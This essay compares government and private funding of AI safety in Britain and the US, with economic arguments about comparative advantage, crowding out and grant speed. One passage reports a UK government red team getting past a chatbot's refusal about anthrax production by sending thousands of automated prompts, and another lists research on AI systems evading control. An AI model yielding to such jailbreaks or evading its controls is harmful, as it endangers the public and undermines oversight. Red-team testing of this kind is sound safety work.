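# What private donors should fund in AI safety once governments fund it too

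## What governments and private donors now pay for

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways its makers never intended. Governments fund it through AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, and through science agencies that fund research. Private donors give directly, through foundations, or through donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities), and they expect no financial return. AI companies also spend money on the safety of their own products, but that is a business cost rather than government or donor funding.

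Private donors began funding AI safety before governments did. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest private funder in the field and has made AI safety grants since 2015. Very few philanthropists then thought seriously about the risks of rapid AI progress, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The British institute, which describes itself as the first state-backed organization of its kind, was founded in November 2023.

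### Britain's institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a red team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, in the spring of 2026, four team members tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused, but after they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The team passes its findings to the company that built the model, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. According to the article, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

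The AI Security Institute red-teams AI models. Its listed research areas also include cyberattacks, AI systems' attempts to evade control, AI's influence on people's views, and ways to make models behave as their developers intend. It briefs ministers and allied governments on what new models can do. It also gives away much of its testing software, including a toolkit called Inspect, and makes research grants to outsiders.

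The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute that November, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" to signal a focus on serious risks with security implications (ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established*, 2025).

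AISI is legally a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator, and it cannot force a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes its access as resting on the goodwill of the leading labs. The companies also do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their best models. Still, goodwill has so far given AISI substantial access. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, AISI was the only government organization outside the United States that got to test it.

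The Star reports that the institute has roughly 100 staff, while the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. Below the senior leaders, salaries go up to £145,000 a year, which is high for a British civil servant but far below what AI companies offer.

The budget takes more untangling, because several figures are in circulation and they measure different things:

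- The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year.
- The 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departmental budgets several years ahead, gave AISI £240 million out of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine gives the span of the £2 billion as 2026-27 to 2029-30. If AISI's share covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year, close to the institute's own number.
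- The Star reported £360 million of government backing in May 2026, without dates. It is tempting to read this as the £240 million plus the £120 million that followed in October, but the article appeared five months before the October announcement.

The newest funding is an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, which HM Treasury promised AISI on October 24, 2026, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The release does not specify the period the money covers. AISI's budget would rise from £66 million a year to a little over £100 million if the money were spread over the three financial years left in the current plan, and would nearly triple if it were all spent in a single year.

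None of these sums includes computing power. AISI has priority access to public supercomputing programs worth more than £1.5 billion, while a charity would have to rent its computing power.

### The American center

The American counterpart is much smaller. It was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in the fall of 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

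The latest name is part of a presidential campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). This matters to anyone tracking funding because federal AI programs now often appear under "SI". For instance, the center's draft testing guidance of November 24 is titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains by using a model, such as how much closer a novice gets to building a weapon.

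CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). As of early November, it had no permanent director, and its officials had begun reporting informally to the White House. Like AISI, CAISSI first gained access to models through voluntary agreements with the leading companies.

The center has no statute of its own, so an administration can rename or reshape it. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the center in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

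The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million a year and another to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman also favored more money. Six years at $20 million comes to $120 million, which is less than the October increase for AISI alone, worth $161 million by the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

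### Other governments and the research programs

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI, many set up with British help. Canada, Japan, France, India, Singapore and China all have one, and Australia opened its own in 2026. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Unlike AISI, the Commission has the power under the Act to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines.

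Governments also pay for safety research outside the institutes, though rarely under that label. The main public programs in Britain and the United States are these:

- **AISI's own grants**, worth more than £15 million in all. They include a £5 million Challenge Fund with awards of up to £200,000 per project, which Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes.
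- **The Alignment Project**, a fund for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The journalist Elizabeth Greenberg quotes Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, as saying that it brings together governments, industry, philanthropists and venture capital.
- **The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)**, a British funder of high-risk science. It received at least £1 billion in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Pinsent Masons, for all its fields together.
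- **UK Research and Innovation**, the country's largest public research funder. It has £1.6 billion for AI up to 2030, and UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* gives cancer screening and clean energy as examples of its uses.
- **The US National Science Foundation**, which NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes as a major federal funder of AI research in general.
- **The National AI Research Resource**, an American pilot program that has given academics access to computing power and data since 2024. The House science committee voted 29–0 to make it permanent.

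The last four are science budgets that include some safety work. Counting all of ARIA's £1 billion or UK Research and Innovation's £1.6 billion as government spending on AI safety would greatly overstate the total.

### The private side

Six funders account for most of the private money. The amounts below, in millions of dollars, cover only AI safety, as far as anyone can separate it from the funders' other causes.

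| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | First half of the year, times two |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimated share of a $1 billion plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | The funder's stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Midpoint of a stated $20–40 million |
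| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| **Sum** | **535** | **1,750** | |

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Longview mainly advises wealthy people, designing their giving plans and recommending grants. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. There are also several much smaller funds, including Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialize in small or fast grants.

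Hardly any of the figures come from audited accounts. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving is the total of the grants that two of its funds list publicly. One of the funds covers global catastrophic risks in general, so the total may include some work that has little to do with AI. But it leaves out unpublished grants, and there may be many. The public lists show 226 grants for 2025, yet according to the Coefficient Giving letter, the technical safety team alone made more than 200. If the lists were complete, almost none would be left for policy work or training.

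The $1 billion forecast for 2026 is the largest number in the table and among the least certain. In the same letter, from March 2026, the chief executive warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff might spend their time building new organizations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. Plans may have changed by the summer. Longview's figure of about $350 million is an extrapolation. It doubles the rise in a running total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. One very large gift in the spring would make this estimate far too high. The OpenAI Foundation's figure covers what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety.

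Totals may also count some grants twice, because an adviser such as Longview can recommend a grant that a donor pays through another fund, and both may report it. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from outside donors in 2025, across all its causes. The overlap is easiest to see among the smaller funds. Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026 and expects to give $20 million, got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, all of whom any full list of funders would already include.

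Private giving is almost certainly rising, even under conservative assumptions. Suppose that Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences all stay at their 2025 level, that Longview moved no money after June, that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives the least it has promised, and that none of the OpenAI Foundation's money counts as safety funding. The 2026 total is then about $640 million, still a fifth more than in 2025. It will not be clear whether giving is rising by a fifth or more than tripling until the funders publish their grants.

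### Setting the two totals side by side

AISI's £66 million is about $89 million at October's exchange rate, and CAISSI adds $10 million. The two best-known institutes in the world therefore have roughly $100 million a year. The six private funders gave more than five times that in 2025. Even if AISI spent its whole October increase in one year, the two institutes would have around $260 million, well below what Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025.

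This comparison flatters the donors, because it counts only two institutes on the state side. The British Budget of October 2026 shows how far the answer moves with the definition. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the package at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms together. The itemized lines in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) add up to £621 million, a sum that includes a chip-design academy and a fund for investing in AI companies. Security programs make up £415 million of it:

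- £165 million for biosecurity, including a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a center that will look for weak points in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a national cyber defense program

At the same exchange rate, £415 million is about $557 million, slightly more than all six private funders gave in 2025. So a single announcement by one government either matches the whole of private philanthropy or comes to less than a third of it, depending on whether defending infrastructure from hackers and tracking pathogens count as AI safety. (The £415 million may also cover several years.)

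Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. AISI's grants to outside researchers total more than £15 million (about $20 million), over a period it does not state. The state spends most of its money in this field on its own staff and their testing, while donors give most of theirs to outside organizations.

Many donors in the field also use hits-based giving to choose those organizations. They fund many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few very large successes will outweigh the rest. These donors judge the portfolio as a whole rather than each grant on its own.

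Coefficient Giving's favorite example is a training program now called MATS. It received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some Stanford students, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and it reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them in government institutes. The example comes from a letter, where a funder can be expected to feature its most successful grant, and the letter leaves out the unsuccessful ones from the same years.

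Private giving to AI safety kept growing while Britain enlarged its institute. Governments and donors now both pay for research, people and tests of the same models, which raises the question of what each should fund.

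## Comparative advantage and whether a grant changes what happens

Economists use comparative advantage to decide how two parties should divide work. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of its other work to do that task than the other party would. In David Ricardo's example, which made the idea famous in 1817, Portugal needed less labor than England to make both wine and cloth, but it still gained by concentrating on wine and buying cloth from England.

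Writers on philanthropy often use "comparative advantage" more loosely, to mean whatever donors are well placed to do. One source of this usage in AI safety is Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay on hits-based giving for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky asked what philanthropists are "structurally better-suited (and worse-suited) to do" than other institutions. He answered that they usually have less money than governments or investors, but do not need to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience. They can therefore back unproven ideas, wait decades for results, and pay for work whose importance only a specialist would recognize.

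That describes what donors can do, but it leaves out what they give up by doing it.

### Who should test and who should advocate

Suppose a government and a foundation can each spend money on testing AI models or on advocacy, which means trying to change public policy or opinion. In made-up units, $1 million buys one or the other of these amounts:

| | Model testing | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 10 | 1 |
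| Foundation | 6 | 3 |

The government gives up 10 units of testing to produce one unit of advocacy, while the foundation gives up only 2, so the foundation has the comparative advantage in advocacy. The government has the comparative advantage in testing, because it gives up a tenth of a unit of advocacy for each unit of testing, while the foundation gives up half a unit.

If the government and the foundation each have $2 million and split it evenly between testing and advocacy, together they produce 16 units of testing and 4 of advocacy. If the government funds only testing and the foundation funds only advocacy, they produce 20 and 6, which is more of both for the same money.

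In this table each party also has an absolute advantage in its own task, meaning that it gets more per dollar, but comparative advantage does not require this. Suppose the government got 4 units of advocacy per $1 million. It would then outperform the foundation at both tasks, but it would give up 2.5 units of testing for each unit of advocacy, while the foundation would give up only 2. The foundation should therefore still be the first to take on advocacy, though the gain from specializing is now small. With the same budgets, the two would produce 16 units of testing and 7 of advocacy if each divided its money evenly between the tasks, and 17.5 and 7 under the best arrangement.

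None of this shows that advocacy is worth doing, which depends on how much good it does. Suppose one unit of advocacy does as much good as *v* units of testing. In the original table, the foundation's $1 million buys either 6 units of testing or 3 units of advocacy, which are worth 3*v* units of testing, so it should choose advocacy only if *v* is above 2. The government should choose advocacy only if *v* is above 10. The division of labor, with the foundation funding advocacy and the government funding testing, is therefore right only when *v* is between 2 and 10. Below 2 both should fund testing, and above 10 both should fund advocacy.

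When one funder has a much larger budget, it may have to do some of the work the other does better. Suppose the government has $100 million, the foundation has $10 million, and the public needs 50 units of advocacy. The foundation can supply only 30, even if it spends its whole budget on advocacy. The government has to supply the other 20, which means it does 200 fewer units of testing. If the budgets are swapped and the public needs 400 units of testing, the government can supply only 100. The foundation should then spend $50 million on the other 300 and the rest on advocacy. If it refused because testing is the state's job, three-quarters of the testing would not happen.

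Private funders of AI safety outspend the British and American institutes combined, so the field looks more like the case of the rich foundation than most fields do. Karnofsky's assumption that governments have more money is therefore doubtful here, at least if one counts only the institutes. A donor cannot assume that governments do enough testing just because they are well suited to it.

A legal bar can override this calculation. If the law forbids the government to advocate, only the foundation can do it, however inefficiently. Suppose the foundation gets only half a unit of advocacy per $1 million. It then gives up 12 units of testing for each unit of advocacy, while the government would give up 10, so the government should do the advocacy if the law allows it. If the law doesn't, the foundation should do it only if a unit of advocacy is worth more than 12 units of testing. Laws limit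 donors too. US tax law restricts how much lobbying charities can do, and no foundation can demand documents from an AI company as the European Commission can.

Comparative advantage also differs from neglectedness, which is how little money and effort a problem receives relative to its size. Neglectedness matters because the first unit of advocacy usually does more good than the hundredth, so *v* is higher when few people are advocating. But a problem can lack funding because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

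### How many years of work a grant buys

The countries in Ricardo's model trade with each other, but a government and a foundation usually don't make agreements, so each has to guess what the other will do. A donor therefore also needs to know a grant's counterfactual value, which is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it.

Take a project that would be useful for five years. If no donor pays for it, there is a 60 percent chance that the state will fund it after 18 months and a 40 percent chance that the state never will. A donor who pays for all five years appears to buy five years of work. In the case where the state would have come in, the donor really adds only the first 1.5 years. In the other case the donor adds all five. On average, the grant buys

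0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.9 years.

Of the five years of work the donor funds, 2.1 would have happened anyway. If a year of work costs $1 million, the donor pays $5 million for 2.9 extra years, or about $1.7 million for each.

The 18-month delay and the 60 percent chance of state funding are both guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the state took three years, the grant would buy 3.8 years. If the chance of state funding were 90 percent, it would buy 1.85 years.

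The donor can do better by committing for 18 months at a time and leaving once the state starts funding the project. The average cost falls to $2.9 million for the same 2.9 extra years of work, so each extra year again costs $1 million. This works only if the state is just as willing to take over a project that already has a private backer. It may not be, because officials may reasonably decide that a project with a rich patron does not need their money. The donor's grant would then crowd out public funding, meaning that it would cause the state to give less.

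Crowding out does the most damage when the donor pays for 18 months and then leaves for good, counting on the state to step in. Without any grant, the project gets an average of 2.1 years of work (a 60 percent chance of 3.5 years). With the grant, the result depends on how the state reacts:

| Chance that the state takes over | Average years of work with the grant | Years the grant adds |
|---|---|---|
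| 80% | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 2.55 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 1.85 | −0.25 |

In the top row, the grant has the opposite effect, known as crowding in. The early work convinces officials, and 1.5 years of private funding lead to 2.2 extra years of work. In the bottom row, the project would have been better off without the donor.

A grant for the full five years guarantees this project, but crowding out can still lower its value. If the agency sees that donors have moved into the area and drops a neighboring project that would have run for two years, the field gains only 0.9 of the 2.9 extra years. But the state also saves the money it would have spent on the original project. The grant has done more than the 2.9 years suggest if the state spends those savings on other good safety research, but not if they go back to the treasury.

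Karnofsky's rule of thumb was to hesitate before funding anything that seems a natural fit for another funder. The donor may only be moving "a little more quickly" than that funder would, or may be paying for something the other funder turned down for good reasons. That second risk deserves more attention than it usually gets. In the example, 2.0 of the 2.9 years the grant buys come from cases where the state never pays. If half of those refusals are because the project is worthless, the grant buys only 1.9 useful years.

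### Why private giving exists beside the state

Economists and political theorists have asked why private donors pay for public goods when governments can tax. In *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy*, Weisbrod (1972) imagined seven voters who share the cost of a public good equally but want different amounts of it. Under majority rule, the government provides the amount the middle voter wants, which is more than three voters want and less than the other three would willingly pay for. Those who want more can move away, set up a lower level of government, buy a private substitute (such as a ship's radar in place of a lighthouse) or pool their money in a voluntary organization. Economists call this explanation the government failure theory of nonprofits.

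Weisbrod expected donors to fund work on a problem before the state does. When only a minority cares about the problem, the majority votes to spend nothing on it, so the minority has to pay. His example is 16th-century England, where philanthropists paid for schools, hospitals, bridges, fire-fighting equipment and the cleaning of harbors when the government provided few civilian services. Donors also funded AI safety before governments did.

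But one field that fits the theory is weak evidence for it, and formal tests have produced conflicting results. *Revisiting the Theory of Government Failure in the Face of Heterogeneous Demands* (2019) tested a refined version, in which a more diverse population leads to lower government funding and so to a larger nonprofit sector, but the data did not support it. The theory is also hard to test because every society is diverse in some respect, as Salamon and Toepler (2015) point out in *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation*.

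Weisbrod expected that when a good is purely public, meaning one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's, an extra unit from one sector would lead to an equal cut in another. Published safety research is close to a purely public good, so a donor who funds it may mainly be saving taxpayers money.

Lester Salamon's theory of voluntary failure turns the order of explanation around. Charities are the normal first response to a new problem, he argues, because a handful of people can start one, while a government has to gather information, arouse the public, persuade officials and pass a law. The state comes in later because charities run into limits of their own. Salamon and Toepler list four:

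- Insufficiency: donors cannot raise enough money, or raise it reliably enough.
- Particularism: they favor some groups and places over others.
- Paternalism: people receive help as a gift rather than as a right.
- Amateurism: volunteers lack professional skills.

Governments tend to be strong in the same four areas, since they can tax, create legal rights and set professional standards. Salamon and Toepler therefore expect governments and nonprofits to cooperate, often with the state paying and nonprofits doing the work. They note that by the late 1980s, government support for American nonprofits was about four times private charitable support.

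In AI safety, insufficiency (too little private money) looks less serious than usual, and particularism (donors favoring particular groups or causes) looks more serious, because so few people decide where the money goes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) concedes this and asks other funders to correct the blind spots of Coefficient and its main partner, Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

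The political theorist Rob Reich sees a different role for foundations, as a means of discovery. He regards them as a threat to democracy because they are barely accountable to anyone, but in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* he defends them because they can run experiments in social policy over a longer period than other institutions can.

Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Coefficient has funded groups that disagreed with each other, including those behind two papers that suggested opposite answers on whether language models would help someone make a biological weapon. Coefficient also ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged Coefficient's views.

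Such an experiment succeeds when someone larger adopts what worked. Coefficient counts Cybench among its successes. It paid Stanford researchers to create this test of AI hacking ability, and national AI safety institutes adopted it. In the calculation for the five-year project, a grant is worth less if the state would have taken up the work anyway, whereas Reich sees the state taking up the work as the purpose of the grant. The two views are compatible if we ask whether the grant made the state more likely to do so, which is the difference between the 80 percent row and the 60 percent row.

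### Whether one funder's money drives out another's

Economists have studied crowding out for decades, mostly by asking how private donors respond when the government spends more. In the simplest theory, donors care only about the total a cause receives, so an extra dollar of government money replaces exactly one dollar of donations. If people also enjoy giving, which economists call a "warm glow", donations fall by less. And if donors take a government grant as a sign that a charity is good, donations may rise.

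Estimates of how government support affects private donations depend heavily on the method. *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2016) pooled the existing studies. About two-thirds of the estimates showed crowding out and one-third showed crowding in. An extra dollar of government support was associated with an average fall of $0.64 in donations in experiments and an average rise of $0.06 in all other studies.

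The experiments show where the larger number comes from. The economists Julia Bredtmann and Fernanda Martínez Flores describe several in *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* (IZA World of Labor). In one of the earliest, students divided money with an anonymous partner. Some students started with $18 and their partner with $2, while others started with $15 and their partner with $5. If students had cared only about the final split, those with $15 would have given exactly $3 less than those with $18. They gave less, but the difference was smaller than $3.

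Small changes in an experiment's setup can greatly change how much crowding out it finds. Crowding out was complete when participants knew that a tax on their own money had paid for the outside support, but there was little when they did not know where the support came from. In another experiment, every dollar that participants gave replaced a dollar that the charity would have received anyway. They still gave away about a fifth of their $10, which is hard to explain without a warm glow from giving.

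Among studies done outside the laboratory, Bredtmann and Martínez Flores emphasize one of 5,000 British charities that applied for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. It compared charities that won grants with those that didn't, before and after the awards. The grants did not reduce charities' other income, and medium-sized charities raised slightly more from other sources. An American study, however, found that state lottery money for education lowered private donations to education by 8 percent.

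Some crowding out happens because charities ask donors for less, and has little to do with donors' motives. James Andreoni, in NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, reports work with Abigail Payne showing that charities cut back their fundraising when they receive government money. The economist Chris Blattman highlights a paper that puts total crowding out at about 72 percent, mostly because of reduced fundraising.

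There is also evidence that donors respond to government spending by shifting where they give. In *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations*, de Wit (2017) found that across 19 countries, higher government spending on health and social protection went with more private giving to other fields, such as the environment, international aid and the arts. This looks like unplanned specialization, although 19 countries are too few to settle the matter. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking compare four families of theory and conclude that none explains why findings vary so much.

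How much of this carries over to the funders of AI safety? Probably not much.

The studies mainly cover ordinary people making small gifts. Most donors do not know how much the government gives to the organizations they support (Horne, Johnson and Van Slyke, cited in de Wit 2019), so they cannot adjust their giving to it. Coefficient Giving employs specialists whose job includes knowing what other funders are doing, so it could react much more strongly than the average donor, in either direction. It also looks for grantees itself, so a drop in a charity's fundraising may affect its giving less. And where six funders provide most of the money, one funder's decision can matter more than the average response across donors.

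The case for the five-year project depends on whether a private grant changes what the state does. Nearly all the research is about the opposite effect, how public money changes private donations. Even if donors hardly react to government funding, governments may still react to private grants.

The closest thing to a test of how large foundations respond to changes in government funding came in 2025, when the US government made cuts to nonprofit funding that the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *A Sector in Crisis* (2026) calls sweeping. That August and September, the center surveyed 227 leaders of foundations that give at least $5 million a year. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 64 percent of foundations had made emergency grants, and 42 percent had made more unrestricted grants than in earlier years. Giving Compass' *Private Foundations Giving Increases in Light of Federal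 Funding Cuts* reports that the MacArthur Foundation raised its payout for 2025 and 2026 to 6 percent of its assets, above the legal minimum of 5 percent.

So large foundations do respond, but these figures do not show how much of the lost money they replaced. An emergency grant can be money that a foundation would have given later anyway. The Hewlett Foundation told MinistryWatch that it had made an extra $50 million in cash available in 2025 without raising its total awards for the year. It did this by paying some new grants faster and bringing forward payments on existing ones.

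Foundations can also bring in money from others. *How do Foundations Help Charities (Beyond Giving them Money)?* examines a $100 million competition whose sponsor later gave some of the losing applicants publicity, introductions and advice. This help brought those charities more than $40 million over the following years. Coefficient describes a similar effect among AI safety donors. Many of its grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can let Good Ventures give about a dollar more.

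Private giving to AI safety has grown alongside Britain's institute, so it has not collapsed. The institute may still have affected how much donors gave. Rapid progress in AI gave both donors and the government a reason to spend more, and nobody can observe how much donors would have given without the institute.

### The argument in three premises

The usual case for a distinct private role in AI safety has the following form:

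1. The state cannot do a certain kind of work, or does it late.
2. Private donors can do it, and will.
3. The work does more good than adding the same money to what the state already does.

Therefore, donors should specialize in that work.

Tuna gave one of the clearest recent statements of the case in a 2026 interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, calling the freedom to take risks "one of philanthropy's most underused, structural advantages". Philanthropists have less need to justify their decisions than governments, which answer to voters, or businesses, which answer to shareholders. Her examples of bets that paid off were the research behind the birth control pill and the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops in poor countries. She defended such bets with the usual argument for hits-based giving. *Open to Experimentation* (Millsap and Chilson, 2021)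 reviews a book that makes much the same case for science, arguing that officials avoid risk because the press and voters punish failures, whereas foundations can reward staff whose risky bets work.

Most of this supports premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 contains two claims with different consequences. If the state can never do the work, the donor adds all five years. If the state can do it but late, the donor adds only the length of the delay, so the case weakens as the state gets faster.

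Premise 2 is less safe than it looks, because donors who are free to act don't always do so. Coefficient was slow in two cases where no voter or shareholder stood in its way. Tuna regrets its slowness on lead poisoning, a problem her team identified in 2019 but held back on, partly to wait for more data and research. Coefficient also admits that it was slow to expand its funding for technical AI safety research after better models had made that research more productive.

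People tend to skip premise 3. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, aimed at philanthropists, says in its summary that governments are under-resourced and ill-equipped to deal with dangerous AI, and that philanthropists "can and must step in" where governments and companies fall short. "Can" is premise 2, but "must" depends on premise 3, which the summary doesn't address. The organization does go on to name the areas it thinks most promising. One of these is improving the government's own capacity, which is close to the alternative donors would consider under premise 3.

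Premise 3 gets skipped partly because the first two premises are much easier to check. Anyone can look up whether a law forbids an agency to do something, or how long a grant program took to open. Premise 3 requires comparing unlike things, such as one more model test and one more meeting with a legislator. Comparative advantage doesn't require that comparison, because it depends only on how much of one output each party gives up to produce more of the other. So it is easy to work out who should do a task and forget to ask whether the task is better than the alternative.

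Donors can also easily mistake neglectedness for value. Coefficient estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to fight climate change in 2023 as they gave to AI safety in 2024. This is good evidence that AI safety gets less money, but not of what the next dollar would achieve. Tuna says in the same interview that a problem can go without funding because it is hard to make progress on, so her team also looks for people with the right expertise and a believable route to success.

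Coefficient does offer an estimate closer to premise 3. It can usually point outside donors to grants that it believes are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. But the estimate compares one private grant with another, not with doing more of what governments do, and Coefficient wants to attract those donors.

The famous successes may also be unrepresentative, because people remember the Green Revolution and forget the projects that governments were right to ignore. Karnofsky acknowledged possible survivorship bias in his list of philanthropic successes. He thought the problem was limited, because the philanthropists on the list would probably have stood out among donors in their fields even before their successful grants. But the failure rate is still unknown, and premise 3 depends on the average result of this sort of giving.

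Combining the two worked examples shows what premise 3 requires. With the original table, the foundation should choose advocacy only if one unit of it is worth more than 2 units of testing. Suppose the state would eventually have paid for much of the extra testing, so that only 58 percent of what the foundation buys is new (2.9 years out of 5). The foundation's $1 million then adds about 3.5 units of testing instead of 6, and one unit of advocacy has to be worth only about 1.2 units of testing. The state's readiness to fund testing makes advocacy much easier to justify, but the foundation still has to show that advocacy works.

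This calculation also assumes that no one else would have paid for the advocacy. The state may be unable to, but other foundations can, and most of them know each other's grantees. If another donor would have funded the advocacy as often and as quickly as the state would have funded testing, the same 58 percent applies to both and the threshold goes back to 2.

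## Speed

How much earlier than the state a private donor can start a project depends on four separate delays:

- noticing that something needs money
- deciding whom to fund
- paying them
- building, which covers hiring, equipment and any permissions the work needs

Funders fully control only how long they take to decide and to pay. How quickly they notice a gap depends on who works for them and what those people focus on. A foundation with specialists on staff can look for gaps, while officials often need a minister to take an interest first. How long building takes is mostly up to the grantee, although a government that hires its own researchers, as with AISI, takes on that delay itself.

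Shortening one delay may not change the total wait much. Suppose noticing takes six months, deciding takes three, paying takes one and building takes five. A funder that decides in a week instead of three months cuts the wait from 15 months to a little over 12.

Payment terms can also slow the building stage. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, the Challenge Fund pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its milestones. A small charity therefore has to find the money for the first salaries itself, unless the institute agrees to a single advance payment, which it considers only in exceptional circumstances.

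### Planned schedules and actual dates

On paper, AISI decides about as fast as the largest private funder.

| Program | Planned time from application or deadline to decision |
|---|---|
| AISI's Challenge Fund | 8 to 10 weeks |
| The Alignment Project, first round | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Coefficient Giving, one team's target | 8 weeks in most cases |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 rounds | Roughly 4 to 5 months |
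| Lightcone Commons, first round | 2 months |
| Lightcone Commons, direct grants | 1 to 2 weeks (a goal for later rounds) |
| Manifund | Days |

The Challenge Fund figure is the sum of AISI's stages: two to four weeks for shortlisting, about two for the full application and up to four for the decision. AISI's parent department, DSIT (2025), allowed 12 weeks when it announced the fund. The Coefficient target comes from its team for bringing people into the field. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, warned that complex proposals could take longer. For technical safety research, Coefficient Giving asks researchers to start with an expression of interest, much as AISI does.

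General science agencies are slower. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, tells applicants to expect a decision after 200 to 600 days, according to a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). The US National Science Foundation has long aimed to answer most applicants within six months. UK Research and Innovation helps pay for the Alignment Project, so at least some of its AI safety money is awarded on AISI's schedule.

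Actual dates make both governments and private donors look worse. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* listing gave September 10, 2025, as the application deadline and November 5 to 19 as the period for decisions. The government named the 60 winners on February 20, 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 23 weeks after the deadline instead of the planned 8 to 10. The winners may have heard earlier, since ministers timed the announcement for the last day of an AI summit in India.

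Private funders have also taken longer than usual to decide. Manifund once applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for up to $1.2 million and waited about five months before the fund decided to give it $90,000. The fund had usually answered within two or three months, but it was changing its process that year.

A schedule also leaves out the wait for a round to open. In February the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026, but the project's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. The institute expects to run other academic grant programs, but a researcher who missed the September 2025 deadline by a day has already waited almost 15 months for another chance at the same fund.

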